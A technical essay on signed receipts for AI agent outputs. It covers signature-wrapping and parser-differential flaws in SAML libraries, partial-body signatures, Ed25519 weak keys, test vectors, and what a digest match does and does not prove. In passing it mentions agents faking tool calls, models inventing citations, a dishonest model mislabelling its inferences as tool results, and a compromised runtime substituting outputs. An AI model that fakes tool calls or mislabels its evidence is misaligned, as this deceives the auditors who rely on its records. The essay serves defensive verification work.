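Somorovsky, Mayer and colleagues, in *On Breaking SAML*, examined 14 major SAML products and libraries over 18 months and found 11 vulnerable, including Salesforce's and IBM's. The attacker needed only one signed assertion, which could be expired and which he could get by registering as an ordinary customer. The usual cause was that the signature module returned only true or false, so the login module had to find the signed assertion again. In three of the 14, a bug let the attacker skip the signature check.

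These flaws are hard to remove. Salesforce's repair was to reject any message with more than one assertion, and the researchers found no way around this check in manual tests. Some months later, their automated tool bypassed it by hiding an assertion inside an element that normally contains a web address.

The products were all XML software, so 11 out of 14 is not an estimate of the rate among receipt verifiers. XML signatures refer to signed elements by an identifier and allow those elements in many places, whereas a receipt with a fixed layout gives an attacker fewer places to hide content. But a receipt verifier that returns only true or false has the same weakness.

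GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* describes two flaws that its researchers and an outside bug hunter found in ruby-saml, a widely used library. The library read each message with two XML parsers, and an attacker could write a message in which each parser found a different signature element. The library then made two checks:

- It verified a genuine SignedInfo element against its genuine signature.
- It hashed the forged assertion and compared the result with a digest that the attacker had supplied.

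Both checks passed, but they were unconnected because no signature covered the second digest. Even with two parsers, the library would have been safe if it had taken the digest from the SignedInfo element it had just verified. GitHub received the first report on 4 November 2024, and the maintainer released a fix on 12 March 2025.

The equivalent mistake for the invoice would be to verify a payload containing D8 and then take output_hash from another payload containing D11. This can happen when an envelope has two payloads.

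NVD's *CVE-2025-66567 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, attributes another bypass to an incomplete fix for one of these flaws. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-66568* (2025) records a third kind of failure in the same library. When the canonicaliser received invalid XML, it could return an empty string instead of an error, and the library computed the digest of that string as if it were valid output.

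A receipt system could fail in the same way. If the runtime's canonicaliser fails silently, the runtime signs the digest of zero bytes. The receipt will then match any stored line on which the verifier's canonicaliser also fails. Canonical JSON always has at least one byte, so a verifier can safely reject the digest of zero bytes in any receipt that specifies JCS.

SimpleSAMLphp, which used the same libraries to check the signature and to read the assertion, resisted all the wrapping attacks that Somorovsky and colleagues tried. But SimpleSAMLphp's *Signature bypass vulnerability* (2025) reports that a bug in the underlying XML library allowed an attacker to make it accept a forged message. Trojanowska-Korepta (2026), in *CVE-2025-54419*, traces a flaw in Node-SAML to the combination of a canonicaliser that departed from its specification and two parsers that produced different results.

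New cases continued to appear in 2026. authentik's *CVE-2026-47201* describes a wrapping flaw in its login software that let anyone with an account at the connected login server sign in as another user. Cyber Security News' *Claude AI Finds SAML Security Flaws* reports that a researcher at Oblique Security used the model Claude Opus to search SAML software for such flaws. He gave it a description of the possible attackers rather than a list of known bugs, and a separate stage had to produce a working attack. The search found complete bypasses in four projects, three of them by signature wrapping. In authentik, some settings allowed an attacker to place an XML comment inside a user name. The signature stayed valid, but the software might read only the part before the comment, which could be another user's name.

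### Signatures that cover only part of what the reader sees

Mailing lists often add a footer to each message, which breaks a DKIM signature over the whole body. RFC 6376 therefore lets the sending server state how many bytes of the body it signed. If the agent's tidy note is 25 bytes long with mail line endings, the server can sign those 25 and leave anything after them unprotected.

Someone who handles the message later can then add "Correction: the total is 4500.00", and the signature stays valid. In a formatted message, the added text can hide the original. RFC 6376 warns senders about this option. It is safest not to use it, and recipients of such a message should at least separate the unsigned part from the rest.

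A receipt for an interrupted output carries the same risk. In the earlier example, the output_bytes field was 40, so a programmer might hash only the first 40 bytes of the stored file. The digest would match D10 whatever came after those bytes, including an "approve": true that the agent never sent. The verifier should hash the whole file and also check that it is 40 bytes long.

Signed PDFs have a similar weakness. A signature in a PDF covers a stated range of bytes, and a program can save later changes by adding data at the end of the file without altering those bytes. Some additions are legitimate, such as a second person's signature, so PDF viewers need rules for which ones to allow. In 2019, Vladislav Mladenov and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum tested 22 desktop viewers with manipulated copies of signed PDFs, and 21 accepted at least one forgery as validly signed. In other attacks,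 the attacker hides content in a document before the victim signs it, then reveals that content afterwards with a small change that viewers permit.

A separate receipt with a digest of the whole file reveals any such addition, because the addition changes the digest. However, a file can look different even when its digest still matches. If an agent returns an HTML report that loads a chart from a website, whoever runs the website can replace the chart without changing the report's digest. A PDF's appearance can also change if it contains scripts or uses fonts that aren't in the file. An output that people will read years later should contain everything it displays and no scripts.

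### Using only the verified bytes

Most of these false acceptances have a common remedy: the program that acts on the output should use only the bytes that the verifier checked. The simplest way to arrange this is to make the verification function return those bytes instead of true or false:

```
checked = verify(receipt, stored_output, trust_anchors)
pay(parse(checked))
```

The function stops with an error unless the result is a match. If the receipt specifies JCS, the function should return the 50 canonical bytes, not the stored copy. These contain only one total, so the payment program will read the amount the verifier read, even if somebody put a second total in the database. (The verifier should still reject the repeated name.)

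The rule also covers files that change between two readings. If the verifier hashes a file and the payment program then opens it again, someone can replace the file in between.

Somorovsky and colleagues recommend the same approach for SAML, but note that a login module sometimes needs the unsigned parts of a message as context. As an alternative, they propose that the signature module mark the signed elements with a fresh random value and give that value to the login module, which ignores everything without the mark. An attacker who can't forge a signature has to guess the value, and the chance of guessing a 128-bit value is 1 in 2^128. Existing SAML software may reject marked messages because the standard doesn't allow the marks. The invoice line needs no surrounding context, so passing on only the verified bytes is enough.

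### Ed25519 keys under which one signature fits several messages

Passing on the verified bytes doesn't help if the trusted public key was crafted to deceive. In Ed25519's verification equation, S·B = R + k·A, the message affects only the product k·A, where A is the public key. With an ordinary key, two different messages practically never give the same product.

But the curve has eight points that each have at most eight distinct multiples. One of them is the curve's equivalent of zero, and every multiple of it is the same point. If A is that point, the message has no effect on the equation, and a signature valid for one receipt is valid for every other. If A is one of the other seven, a signature on one message has a 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8 chance of being valid for another. Josefsson and Liusvaara also allow verifiers to multiply both sides of the equation by 8, which makes all eight points behave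 like zero.

Normal key generation never produces these keys, so outsiders can't use them against an honest signer. But a dishonest company could give its auditor one as its public key and later deny having approved 4.50, because the signature would also fit a receipt for 4500.00 and anybody could have made it. To prevent this, the auditor's program should refuse a new trust anchor if multiplying it by 8 gives the curve's zero. Some libraries reject such keys automatically, but the standard's verification steps don't require it.

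A dishonest signer can also create signatures that pass one version of the equation and fail the other. The company's program would then report a match while the supplier's program reports an invalid receipt. A format can avoid this dispute by specifying which version verifiers must use.

### Testing a verifier

A *test vector* is a fixed input with its correct result. Ed25519 always gives the same signature for the same key and message, so a test vector can specify the signature's exact bytes. Sahu publishes a test key and two linked receipts, with their signing inputs, signatures and digests. A third vector changes the user's name in the first receipt from alice to mallory. A correct verifier must report a bad signature at line 1 and a broken link at line 2.

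These vectors catch gross errors but few subtle ones. Their text is all ASCII, their only numbers are whole milliseconds, and none of the objects that need sorting contains another object. A program that escapes é would pass. The request hash in Chueayen's printed example is so regular that it must be a placeholder. He prints no request to go with it, so readers can't use the example to check whether a program hashes requests correctly.

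*Negative vectors* are inputs that a verifier must reject. Chueayen publishes a set of invalid receipts beside the valid ones, and Farley has a set with embedded keys in several receipt layouts. Farley also has two less usual vectors with valid receipts, which the verifier must accept without presenting their supporting evidence as independent. In one, the issuer has copied the name of a trusted authority's key into the evidence without a valid signature. In the other, the issuer has signed the evidence himself.

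For the invoice, a basic set of tests could be:

| Input | Correct result |
|---|---|
| PostgreSQL's reordered line | Match |
| The total changed to 9.50 | Output changed |
| Two totals, the second of them 4.50 | Output changed |
| All 56 bytes, with the receipt for the first 40 | Output changed |
| A receipt that an attacker signed and put his own key in | Receipt invalid |
| A receipt with two payloads | Receipt invalid |
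| One of the eight unusual points as a trust anchor | The program refuses the key |

A program that rejects everything passes every negative test, so each bad input should differ from a good one in a single respect, and the test should check the reason for the rejection. Programmers can find further cases with a *fuzzer*, a program that generates large numbers of odd inputs. One of GitHub's researchers used a fuzzer to find a message that ruby-saml's two parsers parsed differently. A company could likewise feed odd JSON to its verifier and its payment program and look for inputs that the two interpret differently.

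Test vectors generated by the program under test will repeat its mistakes, so a second, independent program is valuable. Sahu had one implementation produce her vectors and another verify them. She counts four independent verifiers, but two of them probably share code, because one is a compiled program that a command-line auditor uses and the other consists of two modes of that auditor.

Michael Msebenzi's independent verifier for revision 02 of Farley's draft found much more than the contradictory signing input:

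| Fault in revision 02 | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Contradictory rules for the signing input | Correctly signed receipts fail |
| No stated place for the link to the previous receipt | Links fail, or the signature doesn't cover them |
| A fixed signature length | Valid ML-DSA-65 receipts fail |
| A 24-hour limit with no exception for archives | Old receipts fail in an audit |
| No explanation of which side each hash in a Merkle proof belongs on | Valid proofs can fail |
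| Errors in the lists of changes | None on verification |

The Merkle fault is easy to miss in testing, because a program that pads the tree still gets the right result with four or eight fields. Farley's minimum set of vectors now includes a tree whose number of fields isn't a power of two. The set doesn't explicitly require a receipt in each of the two shapes.

Nearly all of the faults Msebenzi found would cause false alarms. A public stress test of revision 01 separately revealed the draft's problem with embedded keys, which causes false acceptances. A company can look for both kinds of fault by having a second programmer write a verifier from the specification alone and then try to get an altered invoice past the first verifier.

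## What a match does not establish about the content

The auditor's program reports a match for the invoice line even though the total is recorded there as 4.50 and is 45.00 on the invoice, because the check never compares the two.

A match supports two statements:

- The holder of this key signed a record that contains the digest D8.
- This copy of the output has the digest D8.

Together they mean that the copy is the line the signer hashed, apart from differences that canonicalisation removes. Readers often conclude more than that, and each further conclusion needs other evidence:

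| Conclusion | Evidence it needs besides the match |
|---|---|
| The company signed the receipt | Something that ties the key to the company |
| The named model wrote the line | Evidence from the hardware or the model's provider |
| The company paid 4.50 | A bank statement |
| The agent approved no other invoices | An independent list of invoices |
| Café Nord charged 4.50 | The invoice, which contradicts it |

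### Records that were false when the signer signed them

A signer can sign false data, either knowingly or because somebody else controls the program that records it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, a position paper of September 2026, therefore separates artefact integrity from source authenticity and capture authenticity. It doesn't define the terms formally, but for the invoice they come down to these questions:

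| Property | Question | Does a match answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact integrity | Is this the line whose digest is in the receipt? | Yes |
| Source authenticity | Did the company's runtime issue the receipt? | Only if the key is known to belong to the runtime |
| Capture authenticity | Did the runtime record what the model returned? | No |

Suppose an intruder controls the runtime. The model returns 45.00 with "approve": false, but the runtime discards that line and signs one with 4.50 and "approve": true. The stored line is intact and the receipt comes from the company's runtime, so a verifier who has only those two items will find nothing wrong. The paper describes the same danger, a compromised runtime that suppresses the real message and registers a harmless substitute. According to the investigation it cites, agents in the Hugging Face attack had some limited success faking tool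 calls. The paper suggests hardware-backed keys, separation of duties and independent monitoring of the recording system, but it doesn't test how well these work.

An honest runtime can also record the wrong model. It records the name of the model it requested, but the provider may have run a cheaper one.

Attested inference reduces this uncertainty. A processor hashes the program loaded into its protected area and signs the hash, called a measurement, with a key that belongs to the chip. The verifier compares the measurement with the known value for that program. If the measurement also covers the model's weights, and the same evidence covers the digests of the input and output, the verifier can conclude that this model produced this output from this input. For that conclusion, the verifier relies on the chip's manufacturer instead of the operator. Tsyrulnikov's receipts depend on this kind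 of evidence.

A zero-knowledge proof can establish the same thing mathematically, but it is slow. According to *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, one such system takes minutes per query and another is reportedly thousands of times slower than running the model. The paper promotes a faster alternative, which is a reason to treat this comparison with caution. Its stronger objection, which applies equally to attested hardware, is that a model can run exactly as intended and still produce a wrong answer. If the named model misread 45.00 as 4.50, even perfect evidence about the computation would only confirm that this model made the mistake.

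### Actions that never ran and records that are missing

An "allow" receipt such as Farley's doesn't show that the action ran, because the payment program may have crashed a second later.

Missing records are harder to notice than altered ones. A chain of receipts, like a segmented stream, still looks intact if someone cuts off its end, and a signed count reveals the deletion only if the auditor knows the count is the latest one. If the runtime never recorded an approval, the chain has no gap to show that it is missing.

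To find missing receipts, the auditor needs a list that the company didn't make from its receipts. For example, the company might have seventeen receipts for October, while its bank statement shows twenty payments or its suppliers confirm twenty invoices. The monitoring program in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* would also look for missing events, but it too would need an independent source to define which events to expect.

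Cryptography can enforce such a list, but somebody still has to draw it up. *H-CRSPV* (2026) describes a scheme to guard against omissions from material that language models release. In the paper's tests on 345 entries in 26 groups, the scheme rejected all six attempted omissions and all 18 substitutions. However, it assumes a trusted registrar. If the registrar leaves an invoice off the list, the scheme will not detect that its receipt is missing.

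### A mathematical proof with two verdicts

Anyone with the invoice can see that 4.50 is wrong. Experts may need days to judge a more difficult output, and they may later change their minds.

In *First Proof*, a public test of AI systems in February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) set ten questions that had come up in their own research and whose answers, as far as they knew, weren't on the internet. They posted the answers in encrypted form and planned to release them on 13 February. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten questions and published its attempts at midnight Pacific time, at the start of 14 February.

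OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that at least six of the solutions had a high chance of being correct. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* quotes his list, which includes problem 2. Mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six, as Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reported. In OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), dated 20 February, the company withdrew its claim about problem 2, which it now believed to be incorrect, and kept the other five. (The Sociable has the order reversed, with five claims growing to six.)

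Suppose OpenAI had signed a receipt for its proof of problem 2 on 14 February. The file would have matched the receipt that day, when the company thought the proof was probably right, and again on 20 February, when the company thought it was wrong. The company changed its mind because of the organisers' commentary and input from mathematicians who had studied the proof.

OpenAI's page gives the time of publication but no hash. A hash published before the official answers can show that an attempt already existed, which is useful in a competition. It does not show that the proof is correct, because a wrong proof can be hashed too.

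A file can also change while the verdict on its contents stays the same. By 20 February, OpenAI's preprint had a new appendix with examples of prompts. Adding an appendix gives a file a new digest even if the proofs are unchanged. If reviewers will discuss ten proofs separately, each proof should therefore have its own digest in a manifest.

The organisers' comments on problem 2 give an idea of what reviewers look for. They concern the organisers' own trial runs with publicly available models, not OpenAI's submission. The problem is to determine whether a single object W works for every object π of a certain kind. In some runs, the model chose a different W for each π, which is a much easier task with a well-known solution. The best run avoided this mistake but relied on a supposedly standard result with a condition that never holds.

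Other trial runs failed in ways familiar to anyone who checks an agent's work. For question 1, a model cited a note for a detailed proof, but the note contained only a short sketch. For question 5, in one run, the model attributed the result to a paper it had invented. For question 8, Abouzaid found the exact error in one solution only after a careful reading. But for question 10, the model's solution was correct and more efficient than the author's.

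Question 10 also shows why nobody can grade proofs by comparing digests. Two correct proofs of the same result almost always have different wording and therefore different digests. A digest can help establish correctness only if somebody has already checked the text it was computed from. If Café Nord published the digest of a canonical line with its true total, any output with that digest would agree with the supplier's figure. This could work for short answers in a fixed format, although the supplier would have to salt the digest.

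Receipts could have helped with a different dispute over First Proof. The rules did not allow people to contribute mathematical ideas. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and asked it to expand parts of proofs after experts had commented. According to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*, the researchers didn't keep clear records of the transcripts. A receipt for every prompt and reply would have let outsiders see how much help the model received, if OpenAI had kept and handed over all the texts. OpenAI also writes that its staff chose the best of a few attempts for some problems. A receipt for the chosen attempt wouldn't reveal the others.

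### Comparing an agent's answer with signed tool results

A program can catch some wrong answers by comparing them with the tool results the agent received. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* uses signed records for this. The model labels each factual claim in its answer by source, such as a tool result or its own inference, and gives the identifier of the receipt that supports it. A program then looks up each receipt and compares its facts and counts with those in the answer.

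The paper's author tested this on 1,800 invented agent responses in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. He left 600 of them correct and inserted errors of six types, 200 of each, into the rest. The invoice examples below are additions:

| Type of error | Invoice example | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | The agent claims to have looked up the order | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when a tool found something | It reports no earlier invoice, but there is one | 91.3% |
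| A wrong fact | It reports 4.50, but the tool returned 45.00 | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | It reports two invoices, but the tool returned three | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a fact | It states that the supplier gave a discount | 82.3% |
| A source the agent never opened | It cites a price list it hasn't read | 78.4% |

The system raised false alarms on 4% of the correct responses and added about 12 milliseconds to each response. The best alternative in the comparison, a trained classifier, detected 68% of the errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct responses.

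The paper gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but by this table it should be 87%, the average of the six figures, because there are equally many errors of each type. The average over the four languages is 91%. Both averages cover the same 1,200 responses, so at least one set of figures must be wrong.

The paper also calls the check deterministic for invented tool calls, wrong counts and false reports of "nothing found", but the system missed between 6% and 12% of these errors. This is probably partly because the program, although it can look up a receipt easily, must first work out from ordinary prose what the agent is claiming. In Chinese, for instance, it sometimes misread numbers because the language groups them in ten-thousands.

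Real agents may do worse than the benchmark suggests. They make subtler mistakes than the ones a researcher inserts, and models followed the labelling instructions only 85% to 92% of the time. A dishonest model could also label all its inferences as tool results.

For the invoice, the comparison works only if the error arose between the tool and the answer:

| What went wrong | Tool result | Agent's answer | Comparison |
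|---|---|---|---|
| The model miscopied the total | 45.00 | 4.50 | Fails, as it should |
| The extraction tool lost a digit's place | 4.50 | 4.50 | Passes |
| The supplier charged for goods it never sent | 45.00 | 45.00 | Passes |

In all three cases, the stored answer matches its receipt.

In the benchmark, 98.7% of the claims in the system's highest category, "Fully Verified", were correct. In most of the exceptions, the tool itself had returned wrong data. But the tools were simulated, so this figure doesn't show how often a real program misreads an invoice. If a company's extraction tool gets 2% of totals wrong and the model copies every total faithfully, the wrong totals will still pass.

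### Committing to an answer before anyone grades it

Competition participants may need to show that they had an answer before the official solution came out, without helping their rivals. They can publish a digest of the answer, called a *commitment*, and reveal the answer later. The organisers of First Proof did something similar with their own solutions. Abouzaid and colleagues state that the published solutions are identical to those they encrypted on 5 February.

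Ramanujan Machine (2026), a project that studies formulas for mathematical constants, ran a challenge throughout July 2026. Participants had to prove a set of formulas, and the organisers asked them not to post complete solutions until 1 August. The challenge's web page lists a name, a SHA-256 digest and a time for each submission. One of the digests is:

```
3ba20131313526154e932fe25b50933988ea7f2c491b5f8c66657fd0a15c3624
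```

The same hash appears twice in the list under the same name, on 16 July and 24 July, so the participant evidently submitted the same file again. Anyone who later obtains the file can hash it and confirm that it was submitted on 16 July, if they trust the organisers' clock. The last submission in the list is recorded at 00:01:49 on 2 August, nearly three minutes after the deadline.

The page lists more than 150 entries, including over 20 under each of two names. It gives no reason for this, but participants may have sent one file for each formula or corrected earlier versions. Multiple entries are still a weakness of commitments in general, because someone can commit to many answers and reveal only the one that turns out to be right.

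Suppose an operator wants to show that its agent can tell genuine invoices from fraudulent ones. Ten invoices are disputed, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible sets of answers. The operator publishes a salted digest of each set, waits for the investigation to finish, and reveals the set with ten correct answers. The digest and its date are genuine, but the agent may have no skill.

Gracia (2026) forecasts which medical research topics will grow, and writes in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* that sealing a forecast proves that "a list existed at a date, not that it is right". Each forecast has exactly twenty topics, so he can't lengthen a list until it contains a success. He also fixes in advance the criterion for success and the success rate to expect from a random choice among the same candidates. For the two newest forecasts, he hashes each entry with a random 16-byte salt, so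 that he can reveal one without revealing the rest.

His figures from past data show how much selection can matter. Choosing 120 of his candidates at random would have found 26.7 fast-growing topics on average. He then shuffled the outcomes 20,000 times, so that no method could beat chance except by luck, and each time kept the best score among all the methods he had tried. The highest of these scores was 47. In an earlier version of his test, choosing the best combination of methods after seeing its score gave 88 successes, and the same procedure run blind gave 82.

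If Gracia withdraws a list, he declares this in a later record, and the old timestamp remains. But he doesn't publish these records, so outsiders have to trust that he has declared every list. A public register such as the Ramanujan Machine's is better here because everyone can count the entries, though it still can't show whether two names belong to the same person.

Organisers can close most of the gap by accepting only one commitment per person for each problem, requiring the person's name and the problem number in the hashed text, and counting unopened commitments as wrong answers.

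Multiple commitments are less dangerous for proofs than for forecasts, since nobody arrives at a correct proof by publishing every possible text. But unreported failures still make a system look more reliable than it is. On 1 August, OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems, which it said cost less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) remarks that the company didn't report how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) does report the number of problems attempted for a later release of 722 manuscripts, which was about 4,000. It adds that about half the manuscripts were unverified at release, and a digest for each of them wouldn't have changed that.

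### Whether a match gives false assurance

Signing unchecked outputs could do harm. A clerk who might otherwise have looked at the invoice may not do so if he sees a green tick and the word "verified" beside 4.50. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* warns of this "false sense of security", and adds that an attacker who controls a tool could have false data labelled "Fully Verified". The paper's benchmark didn't involve human readers, so it didn't measure how often people make this mistake.

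A digest identifies which text a later judgement is about. Suppose a mathematician finds a hole in a proof and the proof's publisher answers that he must have read an old version. If both have the digest, they can settle this in a second and return to whether the proof is valid. Similarly, when Café Nord complains about the underpaid invoice, the company can't change 4.50 to 45.00 in its database undetected and blame the bank. A match is then good evidence that the company's system recorded and signed the wrong total.

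This reply is convincing only if somebody examines the content later. A company that signs 10,000 outputs a month and never compares any of them with an invoice will have accurate records of its outputs but won't know which ones contain mistakes. If it also lets staff believe that signed totals have been checked, it would be better off not showing a verification tick.

The objection is therefore a good reason to change what the program displays, but not to stop signing. Instead of "verified", the program could display "Unchanged since signing. Nobody has compared the total with the invoice." Once somebody has compared them, it can display that person's name and conclusion. A payment program needs the same distinction in its rules, because a match is necessary before it pays but isn't a reason to pay.

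### Authentication and reliability in US courts

Under American evidence law, data can be authentic and still be inadmissible. Rule 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since December 2017, lets a party authenticate a copy of electronic data with a qualified person's written certification instead of live testimony. The usual method is to compare the copy's hash with the original's. According to the committee's note on the rule, the certification establishes only that the item is authentic, so the other side can still object that it is irrelevant or hearsay.

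Suppose the company and Café Nord go to court, and an expert certifies that the line in evidence has the same digest as the line in the company's database. This hardly helps the company prove that the supplier charged 4.50, because the invoice contradicts the line. But the supplier needs little else besides the certified line and the invoice to prove that the company's agent got the total wrong.

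Draft Rule 707, as published for comment in August 2025, would hold machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to the reliability standards for expert testimony, including sufficient data and reliable methods. The draft may have changed since then, so its current status is worth checking when preparing a case. A matching digest wouldn't meet those standards, because it doesn't show how the agent arrived at 4.50.

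### Checks that do concern correctness

**Tests** take the least effort. If the invoice lists three boxes at 15.00 each, a program can multiply the two numbers and reject a total of 4.50. For agents whose tool calls the runtime can't record, *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* recommends checking the format and dates, repeating calculations, opening every cited web page, and asking an independent source about important facts. Some of these checks, such as the format check, would miss the invoice error because 4.50 is a correctly formatted number.

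Comparing the line with the total in the source PDF would catch an extraction error. A person or a different extraction tool should do this, because the same tool would probably repeat its mistake. To find out whether the company owes the money, somebody must also compare the invoice with the order and the delivery note.

Formal proof gives the strongest assurance, but only for claims that can be stated mathematically. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean checks every step. Ramanujan Machine gave formal proofs the highest priority and, to avoid being overwhelmed, promised to evaluate proofs in ordinary prose only "when possible". OpenAI's ten results of 1 August all came with Lean proofs, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. A person must still check that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. For example, if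 someone formalises problem 2 of First Proof so that W may depend on π, Lean will accept a proof of that easier problem.

Most other difficult outputs need expert review, which rarely gives a plain yes or no. The first round of First Proof had no grading scheme. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the next round, in which the organisers tested and graded four systems. Mathematicians refereed the answers blind and rated each as essentially flawless, publishable after minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected (Harvard CMSA, *First Proof, Second Batch*, 2026).

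By October 2026 there had been a third round, with two or three referees for each submission. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that submissions were scored from −1 to 1, with 0.5 or higher counting as correct. The five systems solved nine, seven, four, three and none of the ten problems. A language model graded the paper's own system by comparing its results with the published answers. The paper describes these grades as comparisons of statements, not reviews of proofs, because a correct conclusion can follow from a faulty argument.

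The results of any of these checks can go into a signed record that identifies the output by its digest. If the auditor compares the invoice line with the PDF, whose digest is D6, his record could look like this:

```
{
  "type": "example:content-review",
  "output_hash": "sha256:<D8>",
  "source_hash": "sha256:<D6>",
  "question": "Does the total agree with the invoice?",
  "method": "read by a person",
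  "verdict": "no",
  "reviewer": "auditor-1",
  "issued_at": "2026-11-12T14:30:00Z"
}
```

The auditor signs this record with his own key. The record should include the question he was answering, because "correct" is ambiguous. A line with 45.00 would agree with the invoice even if the goods had never arrived. The record should also include the digest of the source, since the supplier might later send a corrected invoice.

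*Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (2026) mentions two recent proposals. SIP-RC is a document-release profile in which a human approval refers to the hash of what the person approved. ClaimReceipt is a format for judging whether the evidence for a claim is sufficient, and it allows the result "inconclusive". Reviewers need that option when, for example, a scan is too blurred to read.

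A signed review has the same limits as any other receipt. A match shows that the auditor signed the word "no" about the line with digest D8, but he could still be mistaken. Reviews of the same digest can also contradict each other. OpenAI's two opinions on problem 2, "probably correct" and "incorrect", could both have referred to one digest. A publisher who shows only the favourable one leaves out a record, so readers should look for later reviews of the same digest before relying on an old one.

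Once the auditor finds the error, the company should issue a new receipt for the corrected line. With 45 in place of 4.5, the line's canonical form is 49 bytes long and has a new digest, D14. The new receipt can state that it replaces the one containing D8. The company should also keep the old line and its receipt, because they show which total the payment program received on 5 October.
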